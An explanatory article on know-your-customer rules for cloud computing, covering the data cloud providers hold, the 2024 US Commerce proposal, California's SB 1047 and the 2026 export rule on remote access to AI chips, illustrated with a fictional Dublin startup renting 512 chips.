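# Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing: monitoring compute and monitoring customers

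## What cloud providers know about their customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing are existing or proposed laws that require companies that rent out computers to identify their customers. Governments have taken an interest in them largely because of AI. The most advanced AI systems need huge numbers of specialized chips, and many companies that build these systems rent the chips instead of buying them. Some proposals would also require the rental company to tell a government when a customer runs an unusually large computation. The United States has gone furthest, with a proposal in 2024 and an export rule in 2026. How intrusive these rules are depends on what they require beyond the records that rental companies already keep.

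### Renting AI chips

Cloud providers rent out computers over the internet. The relevant kind of rental here is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents a machine and runs its own software on it. Someone who pays for a chatbot subscription, by contrast, is buying a finished product. AI work requires machines with AI accelerators, or AI chips, which do a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. AI computing capacity is usually measured in Nvidia H100s, though Nvidia now sells faster chips.

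Developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, the developer feeds examples through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the numbers inside it (the weights) to make the predictions slightly less wrong, and repeats. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips or more at a single site, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Inference is the use of the finished model. Each question to a chatbot requires a small computation, and a popular product has to run a great many of them.

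Most of the rules focus on single giant training runs, which account for less than half of even a leading developer's computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about equally between inference and research and development. Epoch, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, had earlier found that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

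AI developers rent computing power because data centers cost a great deal to build, and large operators run them more cheaply than small ones can. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist in AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. By renting, OpenAI could expand this quickly without building the data centers itself. Small developers also rent because they may need several hundred chips for a few weeks and then none.

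### Why governments look to the provider

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A government can therefore ask a handful of firms about large AI computations. The 71 percent figure overstates a little how much these firms can report about cloud customers, since Meta has no cloud business and Google uses some of its chips for its own products. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft also rents some capacity from smaller clouds and rents it out to others, in which case the chips' owner may not know who is using them.

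In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) argued that rented chips are also easier to oversee than exported ones. Once a manufacturer has sold a chip abroad, nobody can easily tell who uses it or for what. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, and the provider can measure its use and cut off access at any moment. Heim and Egan also argued that because providers already collect usage figures for billing, controls at this level "do not necessitate privacy trade-offs".

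That last step is too quick, because a figure kept for billing can affect a customer's privacy once it is attached to a name and sent to a ministry, even if nobody has collected anything new. Heim was more careful a few months later in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which accepts that some measures could affect customers' privacy and confidentiality and that governments must weigh reporting duties against misuse and overreach. The paper reassures readers that the largest AI computations come from a limited number of companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals' data much more strictly than companies'. This seems right for OpenAI but is less reassuring for a small firm, where the account details are a person's name and phone number.

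KYC rules for cloud computing are modeled on those for banking. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions to help catch money launderers. After the September 11 attacks, Congress also required banks to verify the identity of anyone opening an account. International standards now set similar requirements for financial institutions around the world.

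Banks check every customer, but the worry about AI is about a small number of very large computations. Heim and Egan note that most cloud use probably involves no advanced AI chips. Could a rule allow large computations to be monitored without monitoring everyone who rents a computer?

### Four kinds of data

The answer turns on which records a rule touches, and it helps to separate four kinds.

*Identity data* covers who the customer is. The *Privacy Notice* (2025) of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, gives examples including names, addresses, phone numbers, bank details, tax numbers, government-issued identification, credit history from credit bureaus, and the IP address and location of the device used to log in. Not every customer supplies all of this. The provider holds these records to collect payment and prevent fraud, and it shares some of them with contractors that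 process payments or assess credit. For an individual, these are the most sensitive of the provider's own records because they link the others to a person. They are also the easiest to fake, and Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this data.

*Usage data* records how many chips a customer used, of which kind, and for how many hours. A provider cannot bill without it, and a customer can hardly tamper with it because the provider does the counting. It reveals little about anyone's private life but a good deal about a firm, including the size and timing of its projects and roughly what it can afford, all of which would be valuable to a competitor.

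Cloud providers also collect *telemetry*, the technical readings from machines while they run, including power draw, the volume of traffic between machines, and how busy each chip is. Engineers need these readings to spot failing hardware and avoid outages. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that central control software periodically collects metrics from the machines that host customers' work. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and reviewed published privacy policies, and concluded that readings for the whole cluster are already routine, while only some providers collect finer ones from inside each machine. Telemetry reveals the type of work being done. A big training run tends to keep its chips steadily busy and to move a lot of data among them but little to the outside world, whereas inference has to send responses to users. Telemetry rarely contains information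 about a named person, though Heim and colleagues caution that some of it could expose details of the customer's data.

*Content* is everything the customer brings or makes: code, training data, model weights, prompts, outputs. It sits on the provider's machines, but the customer controls it, and providers sell their service partly on the promise not to look. AWS describes the system that runs its rental machines as having no mechanism by which any person could log in to a host or read a customer's memory. In a broader policy on staff access to customer data, AWS makes exceptions for requests from the customer, for preventing fraud and abuse, and for complying with the law. The two statements are compatible, since one describes the engineering of a particular system and the other a policy across many services, but they offer different degrees of protection. A policy can change by memo. (Confidential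 computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated even while the chip works on it, would move more of the promise into the hardware.)

Content can also reveal information about people who are not customers. If a hospital trains a model on patient records, the content includes data about the patients, who have no account with the provider and no say in its terms.

Under AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs*, the names and tags that customers give their machines do not count as content, which customers might not expect. AWS advises customers to keep sensitive information out of these labels. An engineer who labels a machine with a client's name and the word "oncology" has put information about the client into the provider's administrative records. Google Cloud (2023) likewise counted resource identifiers and settings as "Service Data", its term for the personal information it gathers in running the service.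 It may use this data for purposes such as billing, security and product improvement.

### A company with 500 chips

Pellworth, a fictional company of 20 people in Dublin, wants to train a model that translates medical records and needs about 500 chips for a month. Suppose it goes to AWS for them, and no KYC law for cloud computing exists.

One of Pellworth's founders opens an AWS account and enters her name, email address, phone number and payment card details. AWS also logs her IP address, browser, time zone and the pages she clicks through. At this stage AWS knows a fair amount about her but almost nothing about Pellworth, including whether it is a real company.

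Pellworth next reserves a block of chips in advance, because the supply of chips rented on demand, by the hour, is unreliable. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. Under the terms in AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a customer can reserve up to 64 machines in one block, up to eight weeks ahead, and cannot cancel. AWS places the machines close together on a fast network. With eight H100s in each machine, the largest block has 512 chips and provides 344,064 chip-hours over four weeks.

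*H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025, updated) lists the October 2026 price as $5.97 per chip-hour, which makes the bill a little over $2 million. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median reserved price across providers of $3.26 in early November, at which Pellworth would pay about $1.1 million for the same block. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* states that the reservation fee is charged at booking. Before any chip runs, the provider therefore knows the start date, location, duration, and type and number of chips, and that a very small company can pay $2 million in advance. It can also guess that the chips are for training, because small jobs seldom need 512 tightly connected chips, but AWS offers the same blocks for experiments and prototypes, so the guess could be wrong.

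OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 3,400 times that of Pellworth's block. An H100 manages at most around 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, so the block could deliver about 10^24 operations in four weeks if every chip ran at full speed. That is roughly one percent of the 10^26-operation reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order. A rule that covers only the largest training runs would not apply to Pellworth, but the provider still has a file on it.

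When the block opens, Pellworth's engineers copy their data and code into AWS's storage and start the machines. AWS's logs now record which user's credentials issued each command and when, which roughly indicates who at Pellworth was working at a given time. AWS can also measure how much data came in, how much power the machines draw and how long they stay busy. Anyone at AWS who examined this pattern could probably confirm that Pellworth is training a model, but not that the model translates medical records. Heim and colleagues judge that it is largely impossible today to check what data a model was trained on, or which model a customer is running, without direct access to the customer's code or data.

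After four weeks the machines shut down. Pellworth has already paid for the reservation, and only smaller charges remain, each with its own line in the billing record. Suppose Pellworth then closes its account. For customers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, AWS deletes content after keeping it for up to 90 days following closure. It may keep contact details and invoices longer for tax and accounting purposes, and some logs in case of disputes or misuse. Google Cloud stated in its 2023 notice that it keeps most of its Service Data for up to 180 days and payment records typically for at least five years. The provider would delete the medical records first and keep the founder's name and the size of the bill longest.

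AWS may still not know who owns Pellworth. Its published examples of the information it collects include "corporate and financial information" but do not mention beneficial owners, the individuals who control a customer company or own a large share of it. The 2024 US proposal would have required providers to identify them. AWS also would not learn in the ordinary course of business whether Pellworth had let another firm use the machines, or whether Pellworth was running another 500 chips at Google that same month.

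## Proposals to identify customers and report training runs, 2021 to 2024

The first American plan to identify cloud customers was aimed at hacking, not AI. On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. By January 2024 the plan also required reporting of large AI training runs. The two aims are hard to combine because catching hackers means checking many small customers, while overseeing the most advanced AI means checking a few very large ones.

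### A measure against hackers

The Department of Commerce's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), describes how a foreign hacker rents a server from an American provider, uses it to steal data or spy, and moves to another before investigators catch up. Resellers make the hacker harder to trace. If a foreign firm rents servers in bulk and sublets them without recording its customers' identities, a court order served on the American provider may produce only the reseller's name.

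Under Order 13984, providers would keep a verified record of each foreign customer's identity, which law enforcement could obtain through legal process. The Secretary could also impose "special measures" to block or restrict the accounts of a foreign person who repeatedly used American servers for attacks, or of customers in a country where many such people operate.

A hacker's server doesn't need AI chips and may cost only a few dollars a month, so a provider cannot pick out likely hackers by how much they spend. Identity checks aimed at hackers therefore have to cover even the smallest accounts.

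In September 2021 the Department of Commerce (2021) published an advance notice asking how to carry out the order. It received 21 comments. Providers collected different data before opening an account, though most asked for at least an email address and a means of payment. Some commenters doubted that the scheme would work, since capable hackers would get around an identity check. More than two years passed before Commerce proposed a rule.

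### Egan and Heim's threshold

AI came into the discussion by another route. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but the restriction applied to selling chips and left renting them alone. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still log in to a data center that had them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the government require providers to run KYC checks on customers who use very large amounts of AI computing. (The same two researchers wrote the comment to Commerce on the advantages of rented chips over exported ones.)

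One of their aims was to find out who was renting the restricted chips, so that the government could cut off particular customers, such as firms linked to the Chinese military. They opposed a ban on all Chinese customers, which they thought would cost American providers business and push China toward its own technology. They also wanted the US government to know who was training the most capable models, whether the developer was American or Chinese, and to have some warning of a sudden advance.

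The scheme would have exempted nearly all customers, because it applied only above a threshold of total computation. Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at about the amount used to train GPT-4, then one of the leading models, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Providers could convert the chip-hours on their bills into operations. They would keep a running total for large customers, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and a customer who reached it without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since developers of leading models use far more computing than anyone else and usually have to negotiate orders that large with the provider's sales staff. The government would review the threshold regularly, because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation.

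Providers would check the few customers above the threshold in detail. Egan and Heim list a company's proof of incorporation, tax number, directors, senior managers and board members. They add the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number of key personnel and beneficial owners. The customer would also explain in general terms what the computing was for, and the provider would watch for use that did not fit the explanation.

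Providers would report a customer to the government if it matched a "high-risk" profile. Some of the suggested criteria are clear-cut, such as being on a US sanctions list, but others are looser. A company could match because a director currently held a post at a research institution in a "country of concern", or because it wanted far more computing than developers normally use for a leading model. Neither is evidence of wrongdoing, though a government looking for sudden advances would want to know about such a large order.

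Egan and Heim also suggested a way to put the scheme into law quickly. Commerce could apply light checks to everyone under Order 13984, which already covered all rented computing, and full checks above the AI threshold. This was convenient, but it extended checks to every customer, whereas the scheme by itself would have affected only the developers of a handful of models.

### Executive Order 14110

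President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI safety, on October 30, 2023. It directed Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person used a US provider to train a large AI model that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The report had to at least identify the customer and disclose the training run. The order also extended identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers.

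The reference to cyber-enabled activity probably comes from the law behind the orders. Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents power over foreign transactions during a declared emergency, and this emergency concerned cyberattacks. Training runs were therefore covered as a possible source of hacking tools, whatever else the models might do. This would also explain why providers had to report only foreign customers. American developers had to report their own largest runs under a separate part of the order.

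The order used a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations until Commerce settled on technical conditions. It omitted Egan and Heim's detailed checks on large domestic customers and their list of high-risk profiles.

### Identity checks in the 2024 proposed rule

On January 29, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security published a single proposed rule to carry out both orders. The bureau presented it as a defense against foreign misuse of American cloud services, "including to train large artificial intelligence (AI) models", but most of the text concerns identity checks that apply whether or not the customer has anything to do with AI.

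The rule defines a provider as any US person that offers IaaS, including American resellers. IaaS covers processing, storage, networking and other basic computing resources. Free trials and ordinary rented web servers count, and Commerce's explanation adds proxies and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors. The definition of IaaS has no minimum size and does not mention AI chips. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, and it reached the upper figure by including every telecommunications reseller in the country. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition had no coherent scope.

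Foreign subsidiaries of American companies do not count as providers. If Pellworth, the fictional Dublin company with 500 chips, signed with a provider's Irish subsidiary, that subsidiary would have no duties as a provider. The text is unclear about whether the subsidiary would have duties as a foreign reseller.

Suppose instead that Pellworth signs with the American parent. Before opening the account, the provider must obtain:

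- the company's name, its principal place of business and the country under whose law it exists
- the places from which it will use the service
- the names of its beneficial owners
- its means and source of payment, such as a card or account number
- an email address and a telephone number
- the IP addresses it uses to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

Unlike a name or an address, the last item, an access log, records the activity of the customer's engineers for as long as the account stays open. Providers often keep such logs for security, but the rule would have made them part of the identity file. Commerce left out national identification numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary for establishing identity. In this respect the rule would have required less information about each person than Egan and Heim proposed, but from far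 more people.

The rule also affects American customers, because a provider has to question every applicant to find out which ones are foreign. In its explanation of the rule, the Department of Commerce says providers would collect the minimum data from all prospective customers. The text of the rule requires the full list only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, but it also requires providers to obtain enough information from every applicant to establish whether they are American, and to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be.

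Once the provider has established that a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the other identity requirements no longer apply. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents, American companies, and anyone located in the United States. A foreign student in Boston is therefore a US person but becomes a foreign customer after going home to Lagos, even if they only use a free trial.

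Verification applies only to foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Someone who does not control the company counts as a beneficial owner only with a share of at least 25 percent. The provider may check documents, use other methods, or combine the two, as long as it forms a "reasonable belief" about who each person is. It also needs written procedures for cases where it cannot form one. These must cover when to refuse an account, whether the customer may use it under restrictions or closer monitoring in the meantime, when to close it, and what help to give a legitimate customer who fails the check. AWS would therefore have to find out who owns Pellworth before renting it any chips.

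If Pellworth rented from a French reseller, the reseller would have to make the same checks. Commerce has little direct power over a French company, so it would enforce this requirement through the American supplier, which could deal only with foreign resellers that maintained a compliant program. If Commerce requested a reseller's written program, the supplier would have ten days to provide it. The supplier would have 30 days to end the relationship if it knew that the reseller had not corrected a failure.

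Each provider would keep its own customer files and send Commerce an annual certification. The certification would describe the provider's procedures, state how many customers it had, list its foreign resellers and give details of foreign accounts it had failed to verify. Commerce would not routinely receive the names of verified customers, so investigators would have to request them.

Providers would keep the files for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account, so that they would be available on request. If a customer stayed for five years, the provider would have to keep the oldest access records for about seven. The rule sets no maximum. Commerce did not propose requiring secure deletion for accounts that turned out to be purely American, but it asked for comments on whether to do so.

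### The exemption for deterring abuse

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity program if it ran an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". The provider would list warning signs of hacking, watch accounts for them, and respond by, for example, contacting the customer, closing the account or notifying law enforcement. The Secretary would decide after consulting the Attorney General, the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, and the Director of National Intelligence. Voluntary cooperation with investigators would count in the provider's favor, as would membership in a consortium developing ways to analyze shared data on abuse without exposing the people in it.

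It is not obvious that customers should prefer an exempt provider. Pellworth's owners might avoid an identity check, but the provider would monitor the company's computer use more closely, and that use can be more sensitive than the owners' identities. On the other hand, suspicious behavior is better evidence of hacking than a foreign address, and a customer whose account shows no such behavior might never notice the program. Much would depend on the warning signs, which the rule largely lets the provider choose.

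No exemption would release a provider from reporting training runs.

### The training report

Under Section 7.308, the part of the rule that concerns AI, Commerce would receive information about named customers without opening an investigation or making a request.

The duty begins when a provider has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. The definition, borrowed from export law, includes awareness that one is highly probable, and regulators can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. The rule does not order providers to inspect what customers are running, but their annual certification must describe the tools they use to detect reportable training runs, which suggests that they are expected to have some.

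A covered transaction is one by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a model that meets Commerce's technical conditions. The words "could result" make the category wide, since any sufficiently large rental might be used for such a run. The rule does not specify a number of operations. Commerce planned to publish the conditions separately, in interpretive rules that it could update as the technology changed. It could then keep up with more efficient training methods, and could also cover many more customers, without rewriting the rule.

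The provider has 15 calendar days to report, counted from the transaction or from the time it learns of it. A foreign reseller has 15 days to report to its American supplier, which must pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. (These deadlines do not quite work together. A reseller that first learned on day 40 what its customer was doing could report on time to a supplier whose own deadline had already passed.)

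The first half of the report covers the customer and largely repeats the identity file: names, including that of the ultimate beneficial owner, addresses, payment details down to credit card and transaction numbers, email, telephone, and IP addresses with the time of each access. It also includes the location from which the training request came. The second half covers the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
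- the expected start and completion dates
- information on training practices, including the model of AI chip
- policies for storing the trained model's weights securely and controlling access to them
- any security breach or insider incident in the past four years that led to unauthorized access to model weights or source code, or to other major damage.

Order 14110 had required only the customer's identity and the existence of the run, so most of this was Commerce's addition. An official could use the estimated operations and the dates to judge how large the model will be and when it might appear. The security questions also make sense if the worry is that someone will steal the model. It is harder to see why Commerce routinely needed a credit card number and a timed log of every access. Those would help an investigator trace a hacker using a false name, and Commerce seems to have carried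 them over from the part of the rule about hackers.

The duty can arise before training begins. In one of the rule's examples, an American company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for the use of its own computers. The American company has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train a model that meets the conditions. The rule treats this as a covered transaction.

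Suppose the credits are worth $500 million, the two companies sign on March 1, and the threshold is 10^26 operations. At $3.26 per chip-hour, the median reserved price in Sarı's index, the credits buy about 153 million hours on H100 chips. At 10^15 operations per second, that is 5.5 × 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 2.2 × 10^26 at 40 percent of full speed. The training run could easily cross the threshold, and the report is due by March 16, perhaps before any of the chips have started. Credits worth $20 million would buy only about 2 × 10^25 operations even at full speed, and would not trigger a report by themselves.

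The investor can fill in some of the form from its own files, including the foreign company's name and address and an estimate of the operations. There may be no access log yet. It will probably have to ask the foreign company for the planned dates, the security policies and the history of breaches. The report therefore also requires the customer to disclose things that the provider would not otherwise know. Commerce could ask further questions about any activity or risk that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have 15 days to answer.

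The penalties would have given providers a reason to report in doubtful cases. Civil fines could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. In the example, twice the value of the credits alone is $1 billion. A willful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The rule contains no comparable penalty for reporting a customer who turns out to be below the threshold.

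### Domestic customers

The proposed rule would not have required a cloud provider to report an American company that trained the largest model in the world on its chips. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues recommended that providers also record and check domestic customers who use computing on the scale of the most advanced models. They wanted to include cloud companies' use of their own chips, so that a company like Google could not avoid oversight because no outside customer was involved.

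"Governing Through the Cloud" describes four roles for cloud providers. As *securers*, they would protect models from theft and data centers from attack. As *record keepers*, they would hold information on customers and usage. Most of it would stay with them unless a law or a warrant required its release, while governments would receive anonymous totals. As *verifiers*, they would check customers' claims against these records, such as a developer's claim to have trained several small models rather than one above the reporting threshold. As *enforcers*, they could refuse to start a very large run until the developer showed that it had notified the government, or could slow or stop a run that broke the rules.

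The proposed rule mainly required providers to verify customers' identities and keep records, with some enforcement against resellers. The broader version would give these private companies much more power over their customers. Some of the largest providers also develop AI models, so they would be checking, and could sometimes halt, their competitors' work. Heim and colleagues acknowledge concerns about competition but expect the effect to be limited because the measures would apply to few companies. They seem right about the number, but that is little reassurance to an affected developer that rents from a competitor.

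California came close to enacting a version that covered domestic customers. Senate Bill 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models that the legislature passed in August 2024, included rules for operators of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details and contact information, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. Until 2027, the bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

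The bill's requirements would have applied to customers of any nationality. Operators would also have had to record IP addresses and times of access, keep compliance records for seven years, and be able to shut down a customer's models promptly. The state's Attorney General could have requested the records, but operators would not have had to report each training run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models.

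| Proposal | Customers covered | Trigger | Data | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Domestic and foreign | Total computation at about the level of GPT-4 | Company documents, directors and owners with personal details, purpose, usage | Provider; government for high-risk customers |
| 2024 proposed rule: identity checks | Foreign customers and owners; Americans until the provider establishes their status | Opening any IaaS account | Name, address, owners, payment, contact details, access log | Provider, for at least two years after the account ends; Commerce gets an annual certification |
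| 2024 proposed rule: training report | Foreign | Knowledge of a transaction that could lead to a covered training run | Identity data, operations, dates, chips, security practices and breaches | Commerce |
| Heim and colleagues | Domestic and foreign | Computing on the scale of the most advanced models | Identity, usage, type of workload | Provider; regulator where law requires it or after a violation |
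| SB 1047 | Domestic and foreign | Use of enough computing to train a covered model | Identity, purpose, payment, contact details, access log | Operator; Attorney General on request |

The identity checks in the federal rule reach by far the most people, and they are the only item in the table that does not depend on how much computing someone uses. SB 1047 would have covered Americans and still affected fewer customers, because its high threshold excluded almost everyone. A government that wants to monitor large training runs evidently needs to identify every foreign customer with a small server only if it is also looking for hackers.

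### After the revocation of Order 14110

Comments on the federal rule closed on April 29, 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final version when President Trump returned to office. On January 20, 2025, he revoked Order 14110, the basis for the training report and the instructions on foreign resellers. He did not revoke Order 13984, which he had signed four years earlier, so the original plan to identify foreign customers still had a presidential order behind it.

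Commerce's proposed rule seems to have stalled without being finalized or formally withdrawn. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as proposed and not enacted in March 2025. In April 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed it as "processing consultation" and showed no events after comments closed two years earlier. Providers therefore have no duty under the proposal to identify foreign customers or report those customers' training runs, although a separate 2026 export rule on remote access to AI chips imposes other duties on some providers.

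The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill in Congress, is another response to Chinese companies renting chips that they cannot buy. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China. According to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let providers report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily. Gottheimer said that companies needed "legal clarity" to do so. This is much weaker than the 2024 training report, because a provider could choose to report nothing. It is also less predictable for customers. Under the 2024 rule, a foreign developer could have worked out from the size of its training run whether its provider had to report it. A voluntary report would depend on what the provider found suspicious.

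Another House bill from the same week would require developers of the most advanced models to report those models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A government could learn more about a model's risks from such a report than from a cloud provider's estimate of the operations used to train it, and the provider would not have to pass on anything about its customers. But the government would have to rely on the developer's honesty, a weakness that Heim and colleagues hoped providers' records could correct.

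As these reports describe them, neither bill would restore the 2024 identity checks or training reports. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

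## The 2026 US export rule on remote access to AI chips

While its 2024 proposal stalled, the Department of Commerce turned to export law to control who rents AI chips. Since November 19, 2026, anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data center abroad has needed a license if they know that the data center will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A data center operator that already has the chips needs a license before it starts to supply such customers, so it has to know who its customers are to determine whether it needs one.

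### Why renting was not exporting

Export law applies when goods, software or technology cross a border, but a chip rented remotely stays where it is. In January 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS took a similar view of software. Letting a foreigner use a program on an American server did not count as exporting it, as long as they could not download it or otherwise receive its code.

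These opinions mattered much more once the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. In November 2023, BIS also began to require a license for shipping the chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore could then no longer buy the chips without a license, but it could still rent them from a Singaporean firm.

BIS tried to address the renting of chips several times before the 2026 rule. In January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) changed the controls on chips and added one on the weights of certain advanced AI models. The framework also gave cloud providers a "red flag", a warning sign that a company must resolve before proceeding. It covered foreign customers who might train a controlled model on rented machines and then take the weights abroad. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would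 not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. This also removed the control on model weights, on which the red flag depended.

Also in May 2025, BIS issued guidance on chips used to train models for Chinese companies. A supplier might need a license if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train such a model and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A supplier can seldom know what a cloud provider's customer will do with a model that doesn't exist yet. The November 2026 rule avoids this difficulty because it depends on where the customer is based.

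According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January 2026 rule ended BIS's presumption that it would refuse licenses to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. BIS began to consider applications case by case. In return, the buyer must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The rule also requires the applicant to list remote users who are located in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. For a data center in China, the list could include most of its customers, and the US government receives it before the chips are exported.

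Congress considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, and the Senate version has two sponsors from each party. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, even if nothing crossed a border. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, expected that cloud companies would need to verify customers and document individual transactions. BIS instead issued the November rule under a 2018 export law.

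### How the license requirement works

The new section 744.24 of the export regulations controls the supply of chips but not the renting of access to them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips when there is "knowledge" that they will go to a data center that gives certain companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, of which China has by far the largest AI industry. BIS will consider license applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

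The requirement also applies after the sale. If a data center bought its chips to serve European customers and later begins to supply a large amount of computing to Chinese ones, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, needs a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase. The rule also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers.

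Data centers already supplying Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions". For a business that has to replace its chips every few years, being unable to buy new ones could be worse than a fine.

The rule applies to data centers abroad, whoever owns them, whereas the 2024 proposal applied to American providers. The rule seems not to cover a data center in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese company, because nobody exports those chips. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that case.

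"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed used in US export controls. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than one percent of the cluster size in California's SB 1047. At the median reserved price of $3.26 per chip-hour, 760 chips cost about $1.8 million a month, which a well-funded startup could afford.

BIS adds together the chips an operator supplies to a customer across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator supplies a Chinese company with 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total of 800 is over the threshold. Sites that only share an owner would presumably count separately.

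BIS is less clear about whether the operator must add up the computing power it supplies to different customers. It refers in one place to computing power supplied to "an entity" and in another to "companies". Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which suggests the firm thinks the customers may be counted together.

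Suppose a Shanghai company buys Pellworth, the fictional Dublin firm with 512 chips. Pellworth's use alone would be about two-thirds of the threshold, but if another Chinese-owned customer of the same size used the same data center, their combined use would be well above it. If the limit applies to each customer separately, the operator would need to examine only those who rent more than about 760 H100s. If it applies to customers' combined use, the operator would have to ask everyone who rents even a few AI chips where their parent company is, because anyone could add to the total.

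### What a data center has to find out

"Knowledge" is the export-law term used in the 2024 proposal. It covers awareness of a high probability and deliberate ignorance as well as certainty. Morrison Foerster notes that the test is knowledge at the time of the transaction. A shipment of chips has a clear date, but a rental lasts for months, and the relevant moment is presumably when the use changes, for instance when a Chinese company acquires the customer. A data center that checked ownership only at sign-up could miss the acquisition.

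BIS also says that data centers and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. An operator in Malaysia would therefore need to establish:

- where the customer has its headquarters
- who owns or controls it, up to the ultimate parent
- whether it is renting for itself or for someone else, since the rule covers indirect access
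- how much TPP it uses across linked sites
- whether any of this has changed since the last check.

Most of these facts concern companies, and the operator has no obvious need for the phone numbers and access logs that the 2024 proposal required. The rule also applies only to advanced AI chips, so it does not affect someone who rents an ordinary server for a website. It is therefore much less intrusive for individuals than the 2024 proposal.

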